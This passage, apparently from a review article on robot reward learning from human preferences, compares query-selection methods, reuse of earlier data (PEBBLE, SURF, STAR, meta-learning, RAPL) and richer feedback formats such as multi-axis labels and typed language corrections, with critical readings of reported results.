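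Modern robot learning mostly uses neural reward models, which have too many weights for the system to track every plausible combination. Instead, the system commonly uses an ensemble, a small group of networks trained on the same labels from different starting weights. Hejna and Sadigh used three. Each network predicts the probability that the person will prefer A, and the system picks the pair for which the predictions have the largest standard deviation. If the three networks predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.33. If the two options are identical, all three networks predict 0.5 and the standard deviation is zero, so this method also avoids choosing identical pairs.

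Selecting clips by the networks' disagreement still produced many that Hejna and Sadigh's users couldn't tell apart, sometimes because the only difference was a slight one in the positions of the robot's joints. The networks take in those positions as exact numbers, and early in training, two networks can predict opposite answers because of a difference of a few millimetres. Their disagreement doesn't measure whether a person can see that difference.

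Information gain can fail for the same reason. Its second term uses a formula for how people choose in which a large enough gap in reward always makes the choice easy. If a candidate reward function depends strongly on something the person can't see, the formula wrongly predicts that they will be confident.

*DAPPER* (2025) later measured how often this happens with real people, and reports that participants couldn't distinguish about 60% of the most similar pairs. When they did express a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time even on similar pairs, and always right once the difference was large enough. If 60% of questions go unanswered, each label takes 2.5 questions on average. A robot that makes two new rollouts per question would then need five rollouts per label.

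Hejna and Sadigh let people skip queries, which prevents wrong answers but doesn't recover the effort spent on the skipped ones. They counted skipped queries towards the total budget, which is fair. *CLARIFY* (2025) instead uses the answers so far to estimate which pairs people can tell apart, filters out many of the ambiguous ones, and then picks from the rest by disagreement.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) used another workaround, which makes its results harder to interpret. It showed its five volunteers each clip's true total reward on the screen, to help when they couldn't decide. The paper argues that the scores didn't determine the answers, since most of the volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip in some comparisons. But they may well have relied on the scores when two clips were close, and on a new task with a physical robot there would be no true reward to display.

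### Do chosen questions beat random ones?

In simulation, selecting which questions to ask usually works better than asking at random, though the benefit varies widely. One method is to ask about the comparisons on which several learned reward models disagree most. Hejna and Sadigh tested this against random choice, using a simulated teacher. It clearly helped on some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. Christiano and colleagues had also used disagreement in 2017, and found that it did worse than random choice on some tasks.

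*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* reports a larger gain. It measured how many questions the reward model needed to reach a 10% error rate: 958 when chosen at random, 563 when chosen by information gain, and 413 with the paper's own method, boundary lookahead. But on pairs with a large difference in reward, the model trained with information gain was less accurate than the one trained on random questions, probably because its questions had concentrated on finer distinctions. This may be a bad trade if the large differences are what matter, such as whether the robot breaks a plate.

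In simulation, *LEMUR* (2026) picked the pairs with the most uncertain answers from a pool ten times larger than needed, and found only a modest gain. How much behaviour each query covered mattered more than which clips the system chose. The gain may have been small partly because an uncertain answer isn't necessarily informative, as the table above shows.

Two 2026 studies tested newer active methods on people. One, *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), changes the scene as well as the rollouts. If a table has no laptop near the robot's path, no pair of rollouts can show whether the person minds the robot carrying coffee over a laptop. The system samples different weights from those still plausible, plans the best rollout for each, and finds the pair of rollouts with the highest information gain. It repeats this in different simulated scenes and shows the person the best pair overall.

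In a study of CRED, 25 people answered six queries per task with each of three methods. The researchers told them what the robot should avoid, so the learned reward could be checked against a true one. On a task of carrying coffee across a table, the median correlation between the two rewards was 0.97 for CRED and 0.75 for a method that drew on ready-made random rollouts in randomly arranged scenes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On a delivery task, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, a significant difference. People also found CRED's questions easier, with a median rating of 6 out of 7 against 4.5.

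The competing method appears to pick the most informative pairs from its random rollouts, so this result is probably not a win over random questions. The study shows that creating better candidates helps, but not how much it helps to choose well among the available ones.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses DemPref's problem with poor demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from people. The new system uses an earlier method to detect which features the demonstrations covered badly, then discards what it inferred about those features and keeps the rest. It chooses its questions by information gain, and can also tell the person which feature to look at.

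In simulation, this improved the learned reward by 13% after five questions, compared with ordinary active querying. In a user study, 12 people answered 10 questions for each of two tasks under each condition. Both the corrected starting point and the explanations significantly improved the reward. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload. The setup was favourable because the researchers gave the system the correct list of badly covered features.

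Explanations had a drawback in simulation. When only one feature needed attention, performance rose at first and then fell, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much the feature should count against everything else.

Everyone in this study answered questions chosen by information gain, and random choice was again tested only in simulation. Both 2026 studies give good evidence that better active methods help people teach a robot, but neither measures how much these methods improve on picking pairs at random when people answer the questions.

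### What changes on a physical robot

Both studies also showed simulated rollouts to people. CRED drew them as arrows over a picture of the scene, and only the finished rewards were used on physical robots. This avoids most of the work of a query, but it requires a simulator that reproduces whatever the person cares about.

Active querying saves less without a simulator. A computer can score 500,000 possible pairs, but a physical arm can't perform them all to see which are worth showing. The system can choose among the rollouts it has already recorded, which saves judging time but no robot time. If it changed the scene for each question, as CRED does, someone would also have to rearrange the table.

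Safety is another obstacle, because the most informative rollout may be dangerous. To learn how much a person minds a knife pointing at them, the robot may need to show a rollout in which it does so. Merker and colleagues used simulated rollouts for this reason. A safety filter would allow the queries to run on hardware, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on such data gives too much reward to behaviour that people would reject.

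Even the larger savings are modest compared with the number of judgements some tasks need. At 200 judgements a day, going from 958 queries to 413 would cut the work from nearly five days to about two. But PEBBLE needed 25,000 queries to open a drawer, even though it already used an ensemble to pick informative comparisons. Halving that number would still leave more than 60 days of work, which is why Hejna and Sadigh looked for savings in data from earlier tasks instead.

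## Can earlier data make a few human answers enough?

A reward model trained from scratch has to learn everything from human answers, even things no person should need to explain, such as that a robot must reach an object before it can move it. It could learn much of this from other data. The robot has recordings of its own attempts that nobody has judged, a laboratory may have labels from other tasks, and a vision network may already be trained on a huge collection of photographs. The human answers would then only need to show what this particular person wants.

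### Reusing the robot's own attempts

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) was meant to reduce the number of queries, though it still took 25,000 to learn to open a drawer. It made two main changes to the 2017 training loop.

First, the robot explores on its own before anyone answers a query. It earns reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The reward for a situation $s$ depends on its distance from $s_k$, the $k$-th closest of the situations already in memory:

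$$r(s) = \ln \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

After 10,000 steps of this, the robot shows varied behaviour, so a person's first answers aren't wasted on two clips of random movement.

The other change is that PEBBLE rescores all stored rollouts after each update to the reward model. Off-policy training can keep learning from old rollouts, but their stored rewards go out of date when new human answers change the reward model. With rescoring, every new answer also improves what the robot learns from old rollouts.

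With 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher, PEBBLE did as well on simulated walking tasks as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The researchers also answered some queries themselves, and taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers, while the 2017 experiment used 900. Another simulated robot had earned the maximum score from a hand-written reward by walking on one leg, and 200 answers taught it to use both.

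Exploration helps less when a robot has to handle objects. Hejna and Sadigh found that it made no large difference on manipulation tasks, probably because an arm can move in many new ways without touching the object it is supposed to move. On a physical robot, rewarding unfamiliar situations would also reward accidents, such as knocking a cup off the table.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, went further and let the reward model label some of the unjudged pairs. If it predicts with at least 99% confidence that a person would prefer clip A, that prediction joins the training data as a synthetic label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 99% confidence requires a gap in summed reward of

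$$\ln \frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.6$$

so the method uses only pairs that the model already scores very differently. On some tasks, the researchers raised the threshold to 99.9%.

SURF also cuts a shorter piece at random from each clip in a labelled pair and keeps the person's label, which gives many training examples per answer. Keeping the label is reasonable for walking, where any half-second looks much like the next, but riskier if the person preferred clip A because the robot dropped the cup at the end of clip B, since the shorter piece of B may not include the drop.

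On a simulated window-opening task, SURF needed 400 answers from a simulated teacher to match training on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500.

But a synthetic label of this kind contains no new information about the person. It can make the reward model more consistent, though it can also reinforce a confident mistake. Later results suggest that the benefit is unreliable. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on six simulated tasks with 100 to 4,000 labels each. SURF averaged 43% of the score that an algorithm reached with the true reward, while PEBBLE averaged 53%.

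### Why a few correct answers can still mislead

Bai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to overfitting. Suppose a person prefers clip A to clip B. The training loss is lower if the reward model scores A 5 points above B rather than 3, and lower still at 10 points. Because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, training keeps pushing the scores apart. With only 100 labels, a neural network can fit every one very confidently using features unrelated to the task.

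Their remedy is to treat each label as slightly uncertain. Instead of aiming for a probability of 1 that the person prefers A, training aims for $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap:

$$R_A - R_B = \ln \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.9 and rises if the gap grows further. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that people answer at random one time in ten, and under that assumption a larger gap always reduces the loss. In the STAR experiments, tasks with few labels did best with a larger $\varepsilon$, which fits the idea that overfitting is worst when labels are scarce.

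The policy can make the problem worse because the learning algorithm chooses actions by estimating how much reward each will eventually bring, so it favours actions whose value it overestimates. STAR computes a second, more cautious estimate using only actions the robot has tried, and keeps the policy close to what that estimate recommends. On a simulated running task, this cut overestimation to 7%, compared with 32% for SURF.

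STAR averaged 94% of the true-reward score over the six tasks. Both parts helped in a test on window opening, where the success rate was 65% with both, 50% without the limit on the gap, 41% without the cautious estimate and 10% with neither. All the experiments ran in simulation, and the networks received exact positions instead of camera images. Images should make overfitting worse, because they contain far more irrelevant detail that a network could fit.

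### Starting from ten earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh used data from other tasks. Opening a door has a lot in common with opening a window or a drawer, so a reward model already trained on windows and drawers shouldn't need to learn doors from scratch.

Simply training one network on all the earlier tasks at once wouldn't work well. If they include both opening and closing a window, a clip that is good for one task is bad for the other, and the network would learn a compromise that suits neither. Hejna and Sadigh instead used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that a little training can turn into a good reward model for any of the tasks:

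$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi), \qquad \text{choose } \psi \text{ to minimise } \sum_i L_i(\psi_i')$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the starting weights and $L_i$ for the preference loss on task $i$. The first expression is one training step of size $\alpha$ on that task, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The second measures how good the starting weights are by adding up the loss after that step over all the tasks. Good starting weights therefore capture what the tasks share and leave the rest easy to change.

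The system then learns a new task through the usual loop of queries and training. Each time new answers arrive, it goes back to the pre-trained weights and adapts them to all the answers so far. Continuing from the latest weights worked less well but was still generally better than PEBBLE.

The researchers tested this on six unfamiliar Meta-World tasks, with a simulated teacher and one twentieth of the queries that PEBBLE had used. The robot succeeded nearly every time on almost all of them. For the drawer task, that is 1,250 queries, which would take about six days instead of 125 at 200 queries a day. Halving the number of queries made little difference on three of the tasks.

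The saving depends on a great deal of earlier data. The ten earlier tasks had 25 variations each, with 6,000 labelled queries per variation, or 1.5 million labels in total. At 200 a day, people would need more than 20 years to supply them. A script generated the labels from the true reward functions, so they cost almost nothing. A laboratory with only physical robots and no reward functions couldn't do the same.

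Hejna and Sadigh suggest a way for such a laboratory to get labels without asking people. If it already has a policy for each earlier task, it can assume, for example, that the window-opening policy opens windows better than the drawer-opening policy, and label pairs of their rollouts accordingly. This would teach the reward model what each task is, but not how people like it done, because a policy that yanks the window open would still count as a good example.

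The method can carry over some information about how a task should be done if the earlier tasks varied in this way. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to learn to run at the speed a user wanted. After pre-training on ten other speeds, the reward model needed only about 100 queries to learn the new one, while PEBBLE performed far worse even with 1,000. This was an easy case because the new speed lay between speeds used in pre-training. The researchers expect that training a reward model from scratch would work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

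### Real users and a real arm

The method needed few enough queries for people to answer them. One expert user trained policies for four simulated tasks. On closing a window, PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the user's answers, and the pre-trained reward model did much better. With the pre-trained model, the user also skipped fewer queries and made fewer mistakes on the harder tasks. This model sends the arm towards objects early on, so the clips show visibly different events and fewer queries are unanswerable.

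When the task was closing a door, the earlier data affected how the robot did it. PEBBLE's robot could make progress by slamming its arm into the door, whereas the pre-trained reward model encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh give this task as an example of pre-training constraining the reward too much, but most people would probably prefer a robot that uses the handle. The earlier data supplied that preference without anyone asking this user about it. The preference was sensible here, but a reward model could learn a bad one in the same way, and removing it would take extra answers.

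In the test with four users, each person gave 48 answers per policy to teach a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a point. The pre-trained version did better for all four. This result is encouraging, but the task is very simple and all of the users knew about robot learning.

The experiment on a physical Franka arm instead tests how well policies transfer from simulation. The researchers trained the policies entirely in simulation, with a simulated teacher, and then ran them on the arm. The table gives the average final distance from the goal.

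| Task | With pre-training | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Push a block, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Push a block, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

Pre-training helped on all four goals. The researchers counted a reach as successful if it ended within 2.5 cm of the target and a push if it ended within 5 cm, but neither method's average error was that small for any goal. Some of the error must come from differences between the simulator and the real arm. The results show that a reward learned this way can produce a policy that partly works on hardware, but not how many human answers a robot would need if it learned on the real arm.

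### Spending human answers on what to look at

Learning from a few answers is harder with camera images, because the reward model has to learn which parts of the image matter as well as how much each one matters. If the arm happened to come from the left in most of the preferred videos, the model may learn to reward coming from the left.

RAPL, the method that Tian and colleagues used to teach their robot to pick up a bag of crisps by its edge, separates the two problems by using human answers only to learn what to look at. A fixed formula then turns what it has learned into a reward. Tian, Xu and colleagues first tested RAPL in simulation in *What Matters to You?* (2023), and the 2024 paper added the physical robot.

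The part that learns is an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers. Two images count as similar if their lists are close. An encoder that has trained on ordinary photographs might treat two pictures of a gripper holding a cup as nearly identical, even if one gripper is touching the inside of the cup. RAPL uses human judgements to change which differences count:

1. A person ranks three videos from best to worst.
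2. Training adjusts the encoder so that the second-best video is closer to the best one than the worst video is.
3. The robot earns reward for rollouts that are close to a video of preferred behaviour.

The second step uses the Bradley-Terry formula with distance in place of reward. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the best video and the second-best, and $d(i,k)$ is the distance between the best and the worst, then

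$$P(j \text{ is closer to } i \text{ than } k \text{ is}) = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

This assumes that good videos resemble each other, which is doubtful if there are two equally good but very different ways to pick up a cup. In the simulated experiments, RAPL compared each rollout with the closest of ten example videos. That should help when scoring rollouts, but it doesn't change how the encoder trains.

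### Matching one video to another

RAPL compares two videos using optimal transport, which matches the frames of one to the frames of the other so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. Comparing the videos frame by frame would penalize a robot for being half a second late.

The distance between the robot's rollout and the preferred video depends on how well their frames can be matched. An encoder turns each frame into numbers, and the more two frames' numbers differ, the worse they match. A rollout frame can be split between several frames of the preferred video, but all frames count equally and each must be fully matched. The distance is the total mismatch under the best matching.

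Suppose each video has only two frames, so each pile holds half of the sand. These are invented costs for moving a full load:

| Robot's frame | To "gripper on handle" | To "cup lifted" |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper on handle | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cup lifted | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Matching each frame to its counterpart has a total cost of half of 0.1 plus half of 0.2, or 0.15. Matching them the other way round has a cost of 0.85, so the first plan is better. Each frame's reward is minus its share of the 0.15, so the first frame gets −0.05 and the second gets −0.10.

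Now suppose the robot grips the cup by its inside, and this raises the first cost from 0.1 to 0.7. The lowest-cost plan and the second frame's reward stay the same, but the first frame's reward falls to −0.35. The robot therefore learns when it went wrong, even though the person only ranked whole videos.

In general, let $c(t,t')$ be the cost between frame $t$ of the rollout and frame $t'$ of the preferred video, and let $\mu_{t,t'}$ be the amount of sand that moves between them. Then

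$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{t} \sum_{t'} c(t,t')\, \mu_{t,t'}, \qquad r_t = -\sum_{t'} c(t,t')\, \mu^*_{t,t'}$$

where each frame sends out or takes in an equal share of the sand. In practice, the system solves a slightly smoothed version that is faster to compute.

One weakness of this formula is that the total reward doesn't depend on the order of the frames. A rollout played backwards would get the same total, because the encoder processes each image separately. This may rarely matter for picking up a cup, because physics and the starting position fix most of the order. It could matter more when people care about order or speed, such as whether the robot slows down before it puts a plate on the table.

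### What RAPL learned in simulation

A simulated teacher ranked the videos in these tests. In one task, a robot had to push an object to a goal without entering an off-limits zone. The researchers compared RAPL with a progress-based reward, which used an encoder trained on 500 demonstrations to recognise corresponding stages of the task. This reward was higher when the current image looked more like an image of the goal.

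When the robot pushed the object through the forbidden zone, the progress-based reward kept rising because it measured how near the task was to completion. RAPL's reward was low for the same behaviour, and a policy trained with RAPL's reward succeeded in about 80% of attempts, as often as one trained on the true reward. An ordinary reward model trained on the same 150 rankings scored the example videos almost as well, so this test is mainly evidence against relying on progress alone.

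RAPL had a larger advantage over ordinary reward learning on a simulated Franka arm, which the user wanted to push two objects to the goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL reached a success rate of about 70%, similar to the true reward, while the ordinary reward model stayed at around 10% or below. The ordinary model improved with 300 rankings but remained far behind. RAPL's success rate fell gradually with fewer rankings, to about 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. The researchers found that the ordinary model relied heavily on the parts of the image showing the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL relied mainly on the objects and the goal.

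If the encoder ignores the robot's body, its reward might also work for a different robot. Tian and colleagues trained the encoder on videos of the Franka arm and used it, without any new rankings, to train a simulated Kuka arm. The Kuka did about as well with this reward as with the true one, while the other learned rewards produced barely any successes. In a simpler simulation, they trained an encoder on videos of a short stick pushing objects and used it to train a longer stick, which succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for the short stick. A laboratory could therefore reuse its human rankings when it replaces its robot, at least for tasks in which the arm's appearance doesn't matter.

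Two features of the simulations made things easier. The policies received the exact positions of the objects and used images only for the reward. The researchers also used their knowledge of the true reward to pick videos in which good, middling and bad behaviour appeared about equally often. A real user would mostly see the current policy's typical behaviour.

### Growing 200 rankings from 20

On the physical Franka arm, the policies Tian and colleagues had trained on demonstrations could often complete the three tasks, but not in the way the user wanted. The robot should pick up the cup and the fork by their handles and the bag of crisps by its edges, and should place the fork gently in a bowl.

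The user ranked 20 sets of videos for each task, and the researchers tuned the encoder on these rankings. They then used RAPL's reward to rank 200 more sets automatically. They trained the policy on these synthetic rankings with DPO, so they needed no simulator.

To test the result, the researchers set up each task in 15 random arrangements. Each time, the robot generated 100 possible movements, grouped them into four types and carried out the most likely type. The user marked the behaviour as good or bad. Each score is the fraction of behaviours marked good.

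| Training | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Crisps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Human labels only | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

RAPL averages 0.67 over the three tasks, the same as the average with 100 human labels. Tian and colleagues describe this as comparable performance with a fifth of the human effort.

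The results support a clear improvement over the starting policy, whose average was 0.27, but there were too few attempts to establish that 20 rankings are as good as 100. With 15 attempts per score, two methods on one task would need to differ by about 0.35 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so RAPL's lower score on the fork and its higher scores on the cup and crisps could all be luck. Even with the tasks combined, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.2 either way, so RAPL could be noticeably worse or better than the human labels.

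The crisps task also separates the methods poorly. An encoder trained only on demonstrations, with no human rankings, scored 0.6 there, matching the score reached with 100 human labels. It scored 0.4 on the cup task and 0.1 on the fork task.

The same user appears to have supplied the rankings and judged the results for each task. That user is the right person to say whether the robot does what they want, but the experiments don't show how well the method would work with a less consistent user or a household whose members disagree. In 2023, Tian and colleagues listed noisy answers and feedback from several people as future work, and the 2024 experiments didn't address either.

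Twenty human rankings can produce 200 useful synthetic ones because the encoder has already been trained on other images and the method assumes that good videos look alike. If the 20 rankings include no video of a fork falling from too high, they contain no evidence that height matters, and the 200 synthetic rankings will all have the same gap. With 100 human labels, a person has more chances to notice that height matters.

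RAPL also saves less working time than the drop from 100 rankings to 20 suggests. At 200 rankings a day, 100 take four hours and 20 take about 50 minutes, so RAPL saves about three hours per task. The robot still has to produce the rollouts that RAPL ranks, though a laboratory with a large store of recordings could keep generating rankings without running the robot.

### Carrying named preferences to a new task

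RAPL still needs new human rankings for each task. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to do without them in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* by reusing labels from other tasks. Their labels identify styles, such as "grasp low" or "grasp high", but don't rank them. The user picks the style when instructing the robot.

The system starts from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, and adds a part that outputs robot movements. It trains on style-labelled demonstrations of earlier tasks, and learns both to carry out a named style and to recognise one in a recording. For a new task, it receives unlabelled demonstrations. A frozen copy of the model labels their styles, and the policy then trains on the demonstrations with those labels.

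The researchers tested five pairs of styles in simulation, such as passing close to an obstacle or staying well away from it. For each pair, the model had trained on eight earlier tasks with 200 labelled demonstrations each. It then labelled demonstrations of a new task with 96.4% accuracy. An off-the-shelf VLM was 51.8% accurate, hardly better than guessing, but it received only images, while the trained model also received the arm's position.

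Labelling the new demonstrations matters because training on a new task without style labels can make the policy lose its ability to follow a requested style. On a grasping task, the policy followed the requested style in 88% of attempts before it trained on the new demonstrations. After it trained on them without labels, the rate fell to 50%, which is chance. The policy reached 90% when it trained with the synthetic labels, and 96% when every demonstration had a correct label.

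The results also held on a physical arm. One test transferred from carrying an object around an obstacle to pushing a bowl past one, and another from air hockey to billiards, where the user could ask for a direct shot or one off the cushion. The robot followed the requested style in 37 of 40 attempts, compared with 21 of 40 when it was trained without the synthetic labels. It completed the task about equally often with or without them. The number of attempts is again small, but the difference in following the requested style is very unlikely to be due to chance.

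It is less certain that this saves much human effort. Hong and colleagues also trained the policy on only ten demonstrations of the new task, with correct labels, and discarded the other 90. It followed the requested style in 75% of attempts on a placing task, compared with 83% using all 100 demonstrations and synthetic labels, and in 86% on the grasping task, compared with 90%. At ten seconds each, a person could label all 100 demonstrations by hand in about 17 minutes. The method becomes worthwhile when a laboratory has hundreds of tasks, or when one demonstration needs labels for many different qualities.

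It also works only for styles that somebody has named in advance and that appear in the new demonstrations. If the labels cover only high and low grasps, a user can't ask the robot to keep its gripper out of the cup.

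## Do richer answers save human effort?

A choice between two rollouts carries at most one bit, and it also merges several judgements into one. Torne and colleagues give the example of a robot moving toast from a tray to a plate. In one rollout it grabs the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In the other it uses a spatula but drops the toast. Most people could say which rollout was cleaner, but to pick an overall winner they must also weigh cleanliness against not dropping the toast. If they weigh these differently from one pair to the next, their labels will contradict each other.

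People comparing robot videos may also overlook less noticeable features and settle on biased criteria. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found signs of both in a study with 12 participants.

Instead of giving a single click, a person could judge several qualities separately, say what should change, or mark where an attempt went wrong. These answers usually take longer, so they save effort only if the robot learns enough more from each one to make up for the extra time.

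### Judging one quality at a time

Torne and colleagues' method, Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), collects a separate preference for each quality, or axis. A person watches two full rollouts side by side and picks the better one for speed, then for hygiene, and so on. If they call the rollouts equal on an axis, the system drops that label. Annotators wrote their own axes for the toast task, but the researchers chose the axes in advance for the other three real tasks, so only the toast task fully tested the "freeform" part.

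A single reward model covers all the axes. It builds on a VLM, which receives the name of an axis and the images from two cameras. At each moment it gives a score based on everything seen so far, and these scores add up to the rollout's total on that axis:

$$r(\tau, l) = \sum_i g(o_{1:i}, l)$$

Here $\tau$ is the rollout, $l$ is the axis name and $o_{1:i}$ is the images up to moment $i$. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each axis separately.

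Because the axis name is ordinary text, the model can learn that "speed" and "fast" mean much the same thing. Separate reward models for each name would have to learn the same concept twice.

The policy trains on all the recorded rollouts, good and bad, with their scores written into the instruction. One instruction for the toast task includes a speed score of 0.5 and a hygiene score of −2.1, measured in standard deviations from the average. The policy learns how a robot moves at both low and high hygiene scores. After training, the user asks for high scores on the axes they care about.

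For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 labels under 41 axis names. Many of the names were near-synonyms, and the researchers grouped them into six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed came up most often. In the shorts-folding task, the labels changed as the robot improved. Early labels were mostly about whether each fold happened at all, and later ones were about wrinkles and alignment.

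### What the robot learned from separate axes

The researchers ran each method 20 times per task on a physical Franka arm. The table shows success rates.

| Training | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Also imitate successful rollouts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Overall choices, same number of pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
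| Overall choices, more pairs to match FPL's labels | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| FPL | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

FPL beat the next best method by 38 percentage points on average, but the cube task inflates this figure. The robot had to put the cube in whichever of three bowls the researchers requested, and only FPL could receive that request, through its scores. The other methods placed the cube roughly at random. Without the cube task, FPL averages 0.73 and the next best method 0.40, so the gap is still 33 points. With 20 attempts per method, FPL's advantage on folding shorts could be luck, but its advantage on plating toast probably isn't.

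FPL gets several labels from each pair, so its gain might have come simply from having more labels. To check this, the researchers collected three to six times as many overall choices. This matched FPL's number of labels on every task except folding shorts, where a full match would have cost too much. The extra choices raised the average from 0.33 to 0.34, as the two rows for overall choices show.

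Results in simulation are more mixed. In a task of putting two objects in the right boxes in the right order, FPL trained on 70 pairs, each compared on five axes, and succeeded 84% of the time. Training on 350 overall choices gave 79%, and on 70 overall choices 73%. The gap between 84% and 79% is well within the margin of error, so the separate axes may have helped here only by supplying more labels.

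In a task of placing a nut on a peg, however, the axes made a clear difference. The robot had to place the nut quickly on the right-hand peg, but the demonstrations included fast placements only on the left-hand peg. A policy trained with one overall score can only be directed towards the best behaviour in its data, which here was slow placement on the right-hand peg. FPL's policy could be given "right peg" and "fast" as joint targets, even though no demonstration combined them. It took 253 steps on average, compared with 392 for a policy trained on the same number of overall choices.

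This ability also depends on the policy's training method. When the researchers averaged FPL's axis scores and used the result to weight ordinary imitation, success on the two-object task fell to 18% with the same human labels. A policy trained on overall choices with FPL's kind of policy training had reached 79%, so most of the drop probably came from changing the training method rather than merging the scores.

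Unlike an overall choice, labels on separate axes don't show how a person trades one quality against another. If every fast rollout spills something, labels for speed and spilling don't show how much spilling the person would accept to save ten seconds, so somebody has to decide that when setting the target scores. The policy also receives no score for a quality that nobody has named as an axis, such as where the knife points.

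### Checking the time saving

Torne and colleagues report that FPL labels take about 50% less time each than overall choices, or more precisely that annotators produce them 1.85 times as fast. The saving comes from watching a pair of videos once and giving several answers. But a pair with five axes also needs five answers, so the time per pair goes up:

$$\frac{5}{1.85} \approx 2.7$$

If an overall choice takes a minute, judging the same pair on five axes takes about 2 minutes 42 seconds, or about 26 seconds for each extra axis. That is much longer than a click takes, so people may be thinking, typing or rewatching part of the video.

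Whether FPL saves time depends on what it replaces. At these rates, labelling the 295 toast pairs on five axes each for FPL would take 13 hours. Making overall choices would take about 5 hours for the same pairs, or about 25 hours for the 1,492 choices in the matched comparison. FPL gets by far the best results of the three. These hours are based on an invented figure of one minute per overall choice, but their ratios follow from the reported speed, if it holds for this task.

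### Telling the robot what to change

A person can also answer in words, such as "move farther from the stove". *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns a reward from such sentences. The person watches one rollout instead of two and types how it should differ.

The system first has to learn what the sentences mean in terms of movement. The researchers give it pairs of rollouts with a sentence describing the difference, for example that B is faster than A. One network turns each rollout into a list of numbers $\phi$, and another turns the sentence into a list $\psi$ of the same length. Training makes the step from A to B point in the same direction as the sentence:

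$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)}}$$

When a user later comments on a rollout $\phi$, the system adds the comment $\psi$ to it. The sum, $\phi + \psi$, represents an imaginary rollout with the requested change, and the reward model learns that the user prefers the imaginary rollout to the real one.

What the user chooses to mention also gives information. Someone who mentions the stove could have mentioned speed instead, so distance from the stove probably matters more to them at that moment. The system therefore also learns that the user prefers the requested change to the alternatives, which gives it several comparisons from one sentence. In simulation, the reward model learned best when it used both kinds of comparison.

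Ten people tried the system with a real arm in a toy kitchen, where the robot had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 typed comments and, in a separate session, 20 pairwise choices. Half started with comments and half with choices. Typed comments took 11.3% less time per query, including the typing, because people watched only one rollout and didn't have to struggle to choose between two similar ones. Participants also rated the behaviour the robot learned from language significantly higher, and their survey scores for the method were 23.9% higher on average.

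They didn't find language easier in every respect. Eight of the ten called comparisons convenient, but only six said the same of language. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes the language approach as almost twice as fast as comparisons. The user study supports a much smaller time saving per query, although the total saving could be larger if the robot needs fewer queries to learn the same thing.

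To prepare the system, the researchers collected 321 rollouts of the spoon task and used a language model to expand the descriptions into 496 sentences. The descriptions covered three features the researchers had chosen: speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't handle comments about objects missing from this data, or vague ones such as "be careful around that stove". For one user teaching one task, the preparation takes far more effort than the typing saves.

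Later work handles imprecise wording better. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections to make a robot follow a set preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The system learned the reward from these corrections and demonstrations from a physical Franka arm by the end of a five-stage sequence. But experts supplied the demonstrations, so ordinary users did only part of the teaching.

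### Stars or pairs?

A rating from one to five stars can carry more information than a choice between two rollouts, up to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, and the person watches one rollout instead of two. But the extra information is useful only if people use the scale consistently.

In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues tested this on a Pepper humanoid robot learning cup-and-ball, a game of swinging a ball on a string into a cup. Thirty people with little experience of robots took part. Some rated each attempt from one to five stars, and the others chose the better of two attempts. Teaching stopped after five successes in a row or 80 attempts.

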